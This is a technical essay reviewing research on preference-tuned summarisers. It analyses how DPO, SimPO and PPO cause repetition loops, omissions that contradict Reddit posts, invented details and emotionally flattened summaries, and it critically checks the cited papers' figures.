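If a model has already written a 15-token sentence once and now gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.9 in the right place, sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities would repeat the whole sentence 21% of the time. If a few copies raise each token's probability to 0.99, the chance of another repeat rises to 86%, and the model would write about six more copies on average before leaving the loop. At temperature 0, it repeats the sentence in both cases. Wang and colleagues model this as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only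 on the current one, and conclude that the expected time to escape at temperature 0 is infinite.

A model can also escape repetition by producing the end token, the marker that finishes its text. Suppose that after a complete summary the end token has a probability of 0.5 and the first word of an earlier sentence has 0.4. At temperature 0, the model stops. If training swaps the two probabilities, the model continues every time, and each repeated sentence makes another more likely. At temperature 1, the same swap would only lower its chance of stopping from 50% to 40%.

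DPO can cause such a shift. If the training text includes end tokens, as it usually does, the loss raises the probability of the end token after the chosen summary and lowers it after the rejected one. When the rejected summaries are mostly shorter, the model learns not to stop early. When the lengths are similar, the two effects roughly cancel, and the loss does not keep the end token's probability at the supervised model's level.

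### A falling end-token probability

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, measured a fall of this kind in clinical dialogue rather than summaries. They trained Chinese-language models to play the therapist in conversations with autistic children, then used preference tuning to stop them from agreeing with a child's wrong answers. The training set had 912 pairs of very short replies.

On a 7B Qwen model, DPO raised the share of replies that avoided this mistake from 58% to 87%, but the text got worse. In one test, the child said that excavators have wings. The DPO model corrected the error and then repeatedly asked "What type of machine is it?"

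| Method | Average length (tokens) | Replies of 30 tokens or more | Repeated 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 9.5 | 2.2% | 0.98% |
| DPO | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.13% |
| SimPO | 7.9 | 1.1% | 0.36% |
| TD-DPO | 7.8 | 0.6% | 0.33% |

A 4-gram is a run of four consecutive units of text, so the last column measures verbatim repetition. To find out why repetition rose, Lai and colleagues gave each model a conversation followed by a complete reference reply and measured the probability of the end token. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than in the supervised model. They then let the models continue for 16 tokens at temperature 0. The DPO model's end-token probability stayed lower throughout, and in a larger share of cases it never rose above 0.3.

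SimPO averages its reward over tokens, and the model trained with it did not repeat itself, which suggests that length matters. But in another version of the training pairs, where GPT-4.1 could rewrite replies freely, the average length gap between chosen and rejected replies widened from about 3.5 characters to 7.6, and repetition under DPO rose only from 4.1% to 4.6%. The looser rewriting changed more than length, but if the length gap were the main cause of repetition, roughly doubling it should have had a larger effect.

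The design of TD-DPO offers a better clue to why loops occur. The method compares the two replies in a pair and, in the rejected reply only, doubles the weight of the tokens that differ and halves the weight of those they share. Training therefore raises the probability of shared tokens at full weight through the chosen reply and lowers it at half weight through the rejected one. When Lai and colleagues applied the weights to the chosen reply instead, the downward effect became the stronger one and repetition reached 5.28%, higher than under ordinary DPO. Weighting both replies gave 1.41%. The end token probably counts as shared, since both replies finish with one. If so, the ranking of these variants by repetition fits the idea that loops follow when training makes the end token less likely.

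The experiment did not change the end token's weight alone, so this remains an inference. Lai and colleagues claim only a correlation between the falling probability and the repetition. The fall might also be partly a symptom, because a model that has learned to write longer replies will assign a lower probability to stopping at the end of a short reference reply. Reddit summaries are several times longer than these replies, and the study did not measure end-token probabilities on TL;DR.

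### Preference training without loops

Other work finds less repetition after preference training than after supervised training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a 0.5B Qwen model to summarise groups of news articles or scientific abstracts. The supervised version produced very long, repetitive text in over 3% of cases. Versions trained with GRPO, including one whose reward came from a model of human preferences, did so in fewer than 0.2% of cases.

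This comparison does not show that reinforcement learning cured the supervised model, because the GRPO runs started from the original chat model and not from the supervised one. Imitation may have introduced the loops. The human-preference reward was not working alone, either. Every GRPO run also had a reward for length,

$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{summary}}|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right),$$

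which gives 1 for a summary of the target length, 0.37 for one twice as long and 0.02 for one five times as long. Before the team settled on this token-level reward, some summaries did reach five times the target. Li and colleagues credit it with encouraging the model to produce an end token in reasonable time.

Summaries that were free of loops were not necessarily good. On the news articles, the model trained on human preferences scored 0.819 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a human-written summary, while the untrained chat model scored 0.842.

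Wang and colleagues used DPO itself to remove repetition. At the software company where they work, a model that explains banking code got stuck in 75–80% of test runs, repeating a business rule, a method name or the closing line of a diagram. A job that normally took 28 minutes could take 160. They built preference pairs in which the chosen output was correct and the rejected one repeated a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. They report that training on these pairs significantly reduced all three kinds of loop and took 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each.

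DPO's summed reward probably helps with pairs like these. If the chosen text has 48 tokens and the looping text has 180, all 180 count towards lowering the looping text's probability, whereas SamPO would count only 48 of them.

### When preference training cures loops and when it may cause them

In both studies, training could penalise loops. Wang and colleagues put loops in the rejected outputs. Li and colleagues trained their models on summaries the models had generated, so a summary that looped lost most of its length reward. PPO and GRPO can penalise the loops a model generates when the reward is lower for repetitive text. That isn't guaranteed, since one TL;DR reward model often scored a title written twice above one written once.

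DPO on the standard TL;DR comparisons has no such correction. The pairs are fixed before training starts, and most of their summaries are short and end properly. The pairs therefore include few looping summaries as rejected examples, and if training lowers the end token's probability, there are no new pairs to correct it. If this explanation is right, adding looping summaries to the rejected side, or sampling new pairs from the model as it trains, should reduce repetition on Reddit posts. An explicit imitation term should also help the model stop, as it appears to have done in the dialogue experiment, although it lowered the win rate on TL;DR.

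Decoding settings determine how often the weakness becomes visible. The looping summary of the dreams was decoded at temperature 0, so it is weak evidence of how the same model would behave with sampling. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to leave a loop, but the model may then invent details if the end token is still improbable.

Wang and colleagues recommend beam search when output has to be the same every time. Beam search develops several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable. With five candidates, it eliminated repetition when the search stopped as soon as five texts were complete. Without that rule, 60% of runs still looped. A text is complete only when it has an end token, so the method depends on some candidates reaching one.

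They also tried a presence penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. A penalty of 1.2 fixed the repeated business rules but not the other two patterns. In the usual implementation, this penalty divides a token's odds by about 3.3 relative to unused tokens, however often the token has occurred. A token with a probability of 99% would still be at about 97%, so the penalty can prevent a loop from starting but may be too weak to break an established one.

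Running the same summariser at several temperatures would help separate the causes. If it loops at temperature 0 but stops normally at 1, the end token is probably only slightly less likely than the start of another sentence. If it runs to the length limit at both temperatures, the end token has become improbable almost everywhere, and changing the decoding is unlikely to be enough.

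## Over-condensed summaries and contradiction of the post

A model that stops too early may leave out something the reader needs, and if the missing word is "not", the summary is false. This may be how SimPO's summary came to describe the dreams as sexual. SimPO's TL;DR summaries were the shortest of any method that Lu and colleagues tested. However, its formula doesn't support blaming its treatment of length for both looping and stopping too early.

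### What SimPO rewards

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) aims to remove a mismatch between training and generation in DPO. DPO rewards a response for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, but the trained model generates text using only its own current probabilities. On general instructions, in almost half of the pairs that a DPO model's reward ranked correctly, the model gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

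SimPO uses that average as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Dividing by the number of tokens $|y|$ turns the sum into an average. There is no reference model, so β no longer sets the price of moving away from one and only scales the reward. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

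The constant γ is the target margin. Under DPO, equal rewards give an implied probability of 50% that the chosen summary is preferred, while under SimPO the chosen summary's reward must exceed the rejected one's by γ to reach 50%. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

The target margin γ divided by β gives the required gap in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected summaries. With β at 2.5 and γ at 1.4, the gap is 0.56, which makes a 32-token chosen summary about 60 million times as likely as a rejected one of the same length. With γ at 0.3, it is about 47 times as likely. Training continues to widen the gap beyond the target, because a pair that has just reached the margin still has half of its maximum weight in the update.

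As Meng and colleagues raised γ, the model ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The chosen responses also became less likely on average. Higher ranking accuracy eventually stopped producing better answers, which is the pattern of over-optimisation.

### A 12-token and a 36-token summary

Suppose the chosen summary has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.0, and one of them has 12 tokens and the other 36. With β at 2.5 and γ at 0.3, the loss is the same whichever summary is longer.

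| Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Gap in total log-probability | Gap in SimPO reward | SimPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 26.4 | 0.5 | 0.598 |
| 36 | 12 | −16.8 | 0.5 | 0.598 |

The third column shows what would happen without the average. A long chosen summary would start far behind a short rejected one only because it has more tokens, and training would have to raise the probability of its tokens a lot to close the gap. When Meng and colleagues removed the average, the model wrote long, repetitive text. For a 7B Mistral model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

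Averaging removes this effect of length, but it doesn't reward short summaries. Two summaries with the same average log-probability get the same reward, and a longer one can easily have a higher average. Suppose a 12-token summary averages −1.0 and the model adds 24 predictable tokens copied from the post, at −0.2 each. The average rises to −0.47 and the reward rises from −2.5 to −1.2. Meng and colleagues found a positive correlation between length and average log-probability even in their SimPO model (0.34, against 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without the average).

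The loss's effect on the end token would also, if anything, make summaries longer. The token occurs once in each summary, and the loss multiplies its gradient by $\beta/|y|$. At the median TL;DR lengths, that factor is 0.078 for a chosen summary of 32 tokens and 0.083 for a rejected one of 30. Training therefore pushes the end token's probability down after the rejected summary slightly harder than it pushes it up after the chosen one.

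SimPO has also lengthened outputs. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with general instructions, the 13B Tulu 2 model's average output rose from 262 tokens before preference tuning to 336 after SimPO. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 40.6% to 29.6%, so SimPO can harm a model without shortening its outputs.

### Why the TL;DR summaries were short

The same small Pythia model became even terser on dialogue than on TL;DR. Its SimPO replies averaged 15 tokens, and it answered "Sure!" where people had preferred "I'll give you the links". The preference data, the training settings and the lack of a reference model could each have contributed.

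The data could explain the length of the TL;DR summaries, which were about as long as the ones people chose, but it does not explain the length of the dialogue replies well. A model trained both with DPO and to imitate the chosen replies averaged 41 tokens per reply, so training with SimPO probably made replies much shorter than those in the data.

An excessive target margin is an unlikely cause. Lu and colleagues report setting a SimPO parameter that appears to be γ, the target margin, to 0.3, which is below the recommended range. The SimPO loss may also explain why their earlier trial with a β of 0.1 collapsed. If γ was 0.3 in that trial too, the chosen summary needed a lead of 3 in average log-probability per token, which makes its typical token about 20 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. Lu and colleagues write that a larger β encourages the model to explore more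 widely, but Meng and colleagues found that raising β kept both DPO and SimPO models closer to the reference model.

SimPO has no reference model, and the SimPO paper warns that without a KL penalty, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. Its experiments showed no such collapse with proper tuning. The paper attributes this to a small learning rate, preference data from many domains, and the tendency of language models to keep what they already know. TL;DR lacks that variety of data, since every example is a summary of a Reddit post.

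A derivation by Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, shows what disappears along with the reference model. They start from an objective that adds a bonus for entropy, meaning variety in the model's output, to the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big], \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

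The same derivation as DPO's gives a loss that directly compares the log-probabilities of the two summaries. SimPO adds the average and the target margin to that loss as practical fixes. In DPO's ideal solution, the reference model's probability multiplies the exponential of the scaled reward, so a summary that the supervised model would rarely write starts at a disadvantage. The ideal solution here depends only on the reward, so nothing in the objective favours the kind of summary that the model learned to write through imitation.

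Çağatan and Akgün then tried the entropy bonus on TL;DR in online reinforcement learning, where a reward model scores newly written summaries. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters with RLOO, which estimates a summary's expected score without an extra network. The 2.8B model, the same size as Lu and colleagues' summariser, over-optimised at all six strengths of the bonus and never beat the supervised model. With an ordinary KL penalty, it stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. The 1B and 6.9B models were stable at low learning rates, but the 1B model did about as well without the bonus.

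The KL penalty grows as a model moves away from the reference model, which pulls it back. The entropy bonus provides no such pull because it increases when the summary becomes less probable. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model is hard to interpret.

SimPO normally trains on fixed pairs, where Çağatan and Akgün find the reference model less important. DPO's margin subtracts the gap the reference model already assigns between the two summaries. When they trained the 1B model on TL;DR with DPO, the batch average of this gap stayed within a fairly narrow range, much like SimPO's fixed margin. They conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation on fixed data. However, a batch average hides differences between pairs, so a fixed margin could still be a poor substitute for the reference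 model's gap on some pairs.

SimPO is also prone to likelihood displacement because its loss doesn't directly control the probability of either summary in a pair (*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, 2025). The paper's method, LMPO, adds a constraint on these probabilities and reaches a similar gap between them with a smaller fall in probability. That would keep the summaries people chose more probable, but the model's own summaries might still not include more of the post.

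Training without a reference model can explain why nothing stopped the summaries from shrinking, but not why they shrank instead of growing. Tulu 2 was also trained without one, and its answers got longer. In that experiment, the version of DPO that averages log-ratios and keeps the reference model produced answers of 283 tokens, compared with 336 for SimPO. Whether outputs get shorter or longer probably depends on the starting model and the data. Lu and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. Researchers could test them by training summarisers with SimPO on TL;DR, with and without a reference model and at several target margins, and counting what the summaries leave out.

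### How an omission becomes a contradiction

Omitting words usually leaves a summary incomplete but true, unless the missing words limit or reverse a claim that stays in. In the dreams post, the missing word would be the "not" in "aren't". *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment* (Xue, Wang and Ji, 2023) gives examples from three more posts, all summarised by a DPO model decoding at temperature 0.

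In one post, an IT worker who is close to quitting would consider staying if the company offered a lot of money, but only if several things also changed. The summary copies "I'd consider waiting it out on the condition that several things change" from the post but separates it from the clause about money, which misstates the worker's conditions. That clause appears at the end of the summary, where the length limit cuts it off before the word "money".

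Omitting when something happened can change the apparent order of events. Another poster moved out of the family home partly because their mother insisted on a bed with 20 pillows. The summary starts with the move and continues, "But my mom insisted on making my bed with 20 pillows", so a reader will assume that she did this after the move. The summary never mentions that she now keeps bringing unwanted things to the new flat.

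Summaries can also attribute a claim to the wrong source or omit the subject. A third poster has missed car payments, finds the car gone and assumes that the bank has repossessed it. In the summary, this guess becomes something the bank told the poster, which could change the advice a stranger would give. SimPO's summary of the online romance in Lu and colleagues' paper begins "online flirt turns into legit relationship", without a subject, so a reader can't tell which of the two people is asking for help.

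These examples show that over-condensation does not depend on length. The summary about the pillows has 60 words and leaves out the mother's deliveries. A different model summarised the car post accurately in 14 words: "Lost job, car gone, no way to pay the debt. What do I do?"

### Invented detail in long summaries

A summary can be false because the model adds something the poster never wrote, not only because it omits something, and a long summary gives the model more opportunities to do this. Xue and colleagues found this problem while testing their method, MEET, which learns separate signals for good and bad summaries and then requests a good one. They compared it with DPO and with Chain-of-Hindsight, an earlier method that uses written prompts as the signal. All three started from GPT-Neo, a 1.3B language model that was small even in 2023, and trained for five epochs on the TL;DR comparisons.

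The DPO summaries were long and mostly copied. For a parent's post about a daughter who had plagiarised part of an essay, the model reproduced several sentences almost word for word until it reached the 128-token limit. Xue and colleagues report that the DPO model also invented details, and that this became more obvious at higher temperatures. But the examples they print contain false statements even at temperature 0.

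| What the poster wrote | DPO at temperature 0 | DPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter is in her first year at university | She has been at university "since she was 11 years old" | The writer is "a psychology undergrad", not a parent |
| Mother keeps bringing unwanted things | Mother's demand for 20 pillows seems to follow the move | "GF brought me 5 large garbage bags full of her crap" |
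| Bought a new car in April, lost job in May | "i sold my old car in April" | "I purchased a used vehicle" |
| Senior developer has quit, poster is unhappy at work | "unhappy with my senior developer for a while" | "Stack Overflow CEO quit a couple weeks ago" |

Some of these statements contradict the post, such as the one that describes a new car as used. Others add unsupported details. For example, at temperature 1, the summary of the car post also identifies the car as a 2012 Hyundai Azera, which the post neither states nor rules out.

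Length and temperature both affect how likely a summary is to contain a false detail. For example, if sampling gives each token a 1% chance of starting a false detail, a 32-token summary has a 28% chance of containing at least one, and a 128-token summary has a 72% chance. Decoding at temperature 0 removes the random choices, but it doesn't help when the most probable continuation is false.

The starting model can't be the only cause, because the other two methods also started from GPT-Neo and their summaries of these posts contain few invented details. The training settings may have contributed. Xue and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for fine-tuning, 20 times the rate in Lu and colleagues' experiment, and trained for five epochs instead of one. By their measure, every model performed best after the last epoch, so the DPO model had apparently not passed its peak. The examples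 don't show how common the errors were, or whether a larger model would make them as often.

At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred MEET's summaries to DPO's on 53% of 128 posts and DPO's on 27%, with ties on the rest. It used the instructions from Lu and colleagues' study, which call for a precise and concise summary of the important points. DPO's copied text would do badly on that test even if every word were true, so the result doesn't measure factual accuracy.

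### Whether preference training notices a contradiction

An explicit reward model can learn to detect at least some contradictions. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on summaries that reversed people's roles, for example by swapping who did something and who it was done to. The 1.3B model scored the original above the reversed version 92.9% of the time, and the 6.7B model did so 97.2% of the time. However, the larger model was worse at penalising a title written twice.

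The reward model's preference for a summary over a version with reversed roles is good evidence that preference training does not ignore meaning. But the test compares a summary with a false version of itself, while in training a false summary may also be more detailed or better written than an accurate one. The reward model combines all of these qualities into one score. If a reversed role lowers that score by half a point and an additional detail raises it by a full point, the false summary still scores higher. The test also covers only reversed roles, and a model that detects those might miss an omitted condition or a guess stated as fact.

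DPO and SimPO have even less chance of noticing, because they never score the summaries that the model writes during training. They learn only from the two summaries in each pair. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) makes this objection to SimPO by working out how the loss changes the logit of each token, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For the correct token at position $t$ of the chosen summary, the upward push is

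$$\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t})\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap minus γ. The paper argues that the target margin keeps this push strong even when the model already prefers the chosen summary, whatever the facts.

The formula supports a more limited conclusion. Its last factor shrinks as the token becomes more probable, so for the same $\Delta$, the push at a probability of 99% is a fiftieth of the push at 50%. The same calculation for the rejected summary gives a downward push with the same kind of factor, so that push is largest when the token is already improbable. Whether the post supports the summary affects either push only through the label that marks one summary as chosen. This is also true of DPO, so the weakness is not specific to the target margin.

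The accuracy of the summaries then depends on how much the labels reflect it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al.) finds that people's overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors, and that raters notice such errors less reliably in text that sounds more assertive. The study was not specific to Reddit posts, but the wedding-dress example in the 2020 data fits its findings, since four of the seven labelers chose the summary with the false statement.

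Suppose two summaries differ only in one factual error, and 55% of raters prefer the accurate one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that learns this preference correctly scores the accurate summary 0.2 points higher. If a difference in coverage persuades 80% of raters, it is worth 1.4 points. Training can therefore favour a summary that contradicts the post but covers more of it, because it scores 1.2 points higher than an accurate summary with less coverage, even though the reward model has learned raters' preferences correctly.

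More preference labels of the same kind would not correct this. They would only teach the reward model the raters' priorities more exactly.

### Rewarding support from the post

One remedy is to score accuracy separately. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit and colleagues rewarded summaries according to an entailment model's estimate of whether the source supports them. They report better faithfulness in both automatic tests and human ratings, but warn that the method can also make summaries less informative or more extractive, meaning that they copy more of the source.

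A summariser can easily raise such a reward by saying less. If each claim in a summary independently has a 5% chance of being false, a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain a false one.

| Claims in the summary | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 8 | 66% |

If a summary makes four claims instead of eight, the chance that the post supports all of them rises by 15 percentage points, even though the model is no more accurate on each claim. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this kind of effect when they tuned a news summariser for factual consistency and its summaries became too brief.

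An entailment reward would catch the claim about sexual dreams, because the post contradicts it. It would miss the omission in "Age gap", because the post fully supports that phrase, even though a stranger needs to know that the girl is 16. Entailment only tests whether the post supports the summary, so a separate reward for coverage is needed to catch important details that the summary leaves out.

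Copying is the other easy way to avoid contradicting the source, because a copied sentence is usually true to it, while paraphrasing can change the meaning. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) trains a summariser with MPO, a method that builds preference pairs from the model's own summaries, without human labels. The chosen summary comes from decoding that favours probable text, and the rejected one from more random sampling. With each iteration of this training, the summaries copied more of the source.

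Xue and colleagues' examples suggest why. At temperature 0, their DPO model mostly copied the post, and at temperature 1 it invented a career in psychology. Training on a pair with the first output chosen and the second rejected would teach a model to avoid the invention, but also to copy. The next round would start from this model, so its chosen summaries would contain even more of the source.

This is the trade-off between faithfulness and abstraction, the ability to restate a post in new and fewer words. A summariser that returned the whole post would never contradict it, but wouldn't shorten it either. Copied text can also be unfaithful. The summary of the IT worker's post copied a clause about a conditional offer but left out the preceding words needed to make it true. Measuring how much a summary copies can therefore show how abstractive it is, but not whether it is faithful.

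A more targeted approach is to train on preference pairs in which the rejected response contains the error. Lai and colleagues did this to teach their therapist model to stop agreeing with a child's wrong answers. For Reddit posts, an accurate summary could be paired with a copy that drops a negation such as "aren't", swaps two people or leaves out a condition. The two summaries would have almost the same length and wording, so the model couldn't tell them apart by how short they are or how much they copy from the post.

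The speed at which SimPO learns from such pairs would depend on summary length. If training widens the log-probability gap on the one decisive word by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged, the SimPO margin grows by $2.5 \times 5/12$, or about 1.04, in a 12-token summary and by 0.35 in a 36-token summary. The DPO margin would grow by the same amount at both lengths, because DPO adds the log-ratios without averaging them.

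## Whether preference tuning removes emotion from summaries

For many Reddit posts, a summary has to include the poster's feelings. The woman who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress began by saying she wasn't sure whether she wanted advice or was having "a small rant". She mentions "major anxiety" in her title, and a summary that gave only the events would leave readers with little to respond to. The same is true of the dream post, because its problem is an emotional conflict.

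In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers no separate instruction about emotion. The labelers compared summaries on six qualities, giving more weight to the earlier ones: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. A feeling could count towards a post's essence, but matching its tone came under style, the last quality, so a labeler could reasonably choose the flatter of two summaries. A narrow majority did so for the wedding post, preferring the summary that mentioned "doubts" to the one that mentioned the woman's fear of crying. If labelers often choose this way, preference tuning could teach a model to write neutrally.

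### A first date at the beach

One example from the same study points the other way. A 20-year-old man asks for tips on his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day. He says he is "really nervous and excited" and later "a bit scared". In his own TL;DR, he uses the word "terrified".

The 6.7B supervised model mentioned the date, the beach and the request for advice, but no feelings. The preference-tuned model of the same size added "I'm a bit nervous and excited". The two summaries have 25 and 28 words, so length doesn't explain the difference. However, the tuned model weakened the feeling by replacing the post's "really" with "a bit". Stiennon and colleagues picked this post because it was short, so the example shows only that a tuned model can keep an emotion that the supervised model drops.

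### The case that tuning makes summaries neutral

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* that preference tuning generally makes summaries less emotional. They tuned two language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on TL;DR and on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles, using only texts with a clearly positive or negative tone. They then scored the summaries with a sentiment classifier, a model that rates how positive or negative a text is. Their main measure is the variance of these scores across the dataset, which falls if every summary becomes more neutral because the scores move closer together.

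| Method | β | Sentiment variance | Change from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Krasitskii and colleagues describe the drop as 30–40% for PPO and 25–30% for DPO, but none of the three PPO results and only one of the DPO results falls within the range given for its method. Variance also exaggerates the effect because it squares distances from the average. A 42% drop in variance means the scores lie about 24% closer to their average.

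ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, rose from 35.8 for the supervised model to 37.1 for the most neutral PPO model, so a developer who watched only that metric would see an improvement.

A small human evaluation supports the main finding. Three annotators rated 50 pairs of summaries for neutrality, with lower ratings meaning more neutral. The supervised model averaged 3.4 and the PPO model averaged 2.1. The annotators agreed fairly well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is the study's best evidence, because people noticed the difference without relying on a classifier. But the paper doesn't give the ends of the rating scale or the spread of the ratings, and the annotators didn't rate whether the summaries conveyed the poster's feelings correctly.

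### Why the KL penalty is an unlikely cause

Krasitskii and colleagues mainly blame the KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model close to the supervised one. They argue that the penalty suppresses emotional words because these are often rare and unpredictable.

However, the penalty depends on how much a word's probability has changed, not on how rare the word is. If "devastated" has a probability of 0.1% under both the supervised model and the tuned one, its log-ratio is zero and the penalty doesn't discourage it. The two models are identical at the start of PPO training, so the penalty is zero for every word. It can make an emotional word less likely only after the reward has made that word more likely than it was under the supervised model.

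A stronger penalty should therefore bring the variance back towards 0.210. Suppose a summariser can describe a feeling in neutral or emotional words, the supervised model uses each half the time, and the reward model scores neutral wording 0.2 points higher. In the ideal solution, tuning multiplies the odds of neutral wording by $e^{0.2/\beta}$.

| β | Factor | Share of neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
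| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |
| 0.10 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.20 | 2.7 | 73% |

If the reward model favours neutral wording, neutral wording becomes less common as β rises. If it favours emotional wording, neutral wording becomes more common as β rises but never exceeds the supervised model's 50%. Neither case matches the reported results, in which the summaries are more neutral than the supervised model's and become more so as β rises. The DPO results have the same problem, since a larger β also holds a DPO model closer to the reference model.

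Real training involves more than a choice between two wordings. A weak penalty might allow over-optimised, highly charged language, like the "dumbass" and "pls" of the 2020 summaries, while a moderate one might leave the text neutral. But the reward would then be pushing the text towards neutrality, and a large enough β would still undo that effect. Perhaps 0.20 wasn't large enough for this reward model. The study doesn't report the KL divergence of any model, so readers can't check whether a higher β kept the models closer to their starting point.

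The reward is a more plausible cause. Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on many people's choices may score neutral wording higher because few of them object to it. That would fit a labelling guide that puts style last. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the reward model's scores for pairs of summaries that differ only in how strongly they express a feeling.

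### The 82% figure

The main evidence that the KL penalty suppresses emotional words is an analysis that Krasitskii and colleagues call policy attribution. It divides the training signal into three parts (the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's cap on each update) and estimates how each part affects emotional words. They conclude that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative effect on these words.

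The published figures give a positive and a negative share for each part, which add up to 1. The negative shares are 0.58 for the reward, 0.82 for the penalty and 0.75 for the cap. The 82% therefore appears to mean that most of the penalty's own effect was negative. The three figures can't be shares of the total negative effect, because they add up to 215%.

The method is also unclear. It adapts integrated gradients, a technique that normally multiplies the change in an input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. The paper's formula instead multiplies the change in the model's parameters by a slope with respect to a word's log-probability. Parameters and log-probabilities are different quantities, and the paper doesn't explain how the product becomes a single score for each word.

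### A remedy that lowering β may match

The proposed remedy starts from a β of 0.10 and reduces the penalty on words that carry sentiment by 30% in one version and 50% in another.

| Training | Sentiment variance | Share of lost variance recovered | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, β = 0.10 | 0.121 | – | 36.8 |
| Penalty reduced by 30% on sentiment words | 0.158 | 42% | 36.5 |
| Penalty reduced by 50% on sentiment words | 0.167 | 52% | 36.3 |
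| PPO, β = 0.05 | 0.184 | 71% | 36.2 |

Krasitskii and colleagues report that the two versions reduce the drift towards neutrality by 18.2% and 21.7%. It isn't obvious how they derived those figures from the variances. The closest match is the gain in variance divided by the supervised model's variance, which gives 17.6% and 21.9%. The gain is about twice the reported percentages when divided by the variance that PPO had removed. In the human evaluation, the average rating rose from 2.1 to 2.9, about 60% of the way back to the supervised model's rating.

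The last row of the table raises a bigger doubt, because halving the penalty on every word restored more variance than halving it only on sentiment words, with almost the same ROUGE-L. The selective version might still be safer, because a low β makes over-optimisation more likely, but the study doesn't compare the two on any other measure of quality.

Relaxing the penalty also increases the reward's effect on emotional words, whether that effect is to add or remove them. If the reward model scores neutral summaries higher, a weaker penalty should make emotional words disappear faster. Relaxing the penalty can help only if the reward model already scores summaries with emotional words higher, or if the penalty itself suppresses those words.

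### Eight languages and an earlier paper

The study also covers summaries in eight languages, and concludes that tuning suppresses emotion most in languages with complex word forms, such as Finnish and Hungarian. But sentiment variance is lowest in English, at 0.121, compared with 0.163 in Finnish, 0.175 in Hungarian and 0.187 in Arabic, which suggests the opposite. The supervised model's variance in each language might have supported the conclusion, but the paper doesn't report it. The same problem affects its comparison of summary types. The paper says that summaries in new words lose the most sentiment variance and that copied extracts preserve feeling better, yet it reports a variance of 0.208 for the first and 0.142 for the second.

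The closest thing to a replication is *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, so it isn't independent. It used the same models, datasets and values of β for PPO. Variance falls from 0.58 to 0.51 to 0.44 as β rises, a much gentler decline from a much higher level than in the later paper. The earlier paper defines variance as the spread of scores within a text, and the later one defines it as the spread across the dataset. That could explain the different numbers, except that the earlier paper also reports 0.121 for PPO and 0.210 for the supervised model when it tests the remedy. It attributes 62% of the suppression to the KL penalty, compared with 82% in the later paper.

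The ranking of languages is also reversed. In the earlier paper, variance drops between source text and summary by 25% in English (from 0.72 to 0.54) and by 38% in Hungarian (from 0.64 to 0.40). These figures fit the claim about complex word forms, but they compare the tuned summaries with the source texts and leave out the supervised model, so the loss could have occurred before preference tuning began. The researchers also used machine translation to produce the texts in other languages, which they acknowledge may have changed the strength of the sentiment.

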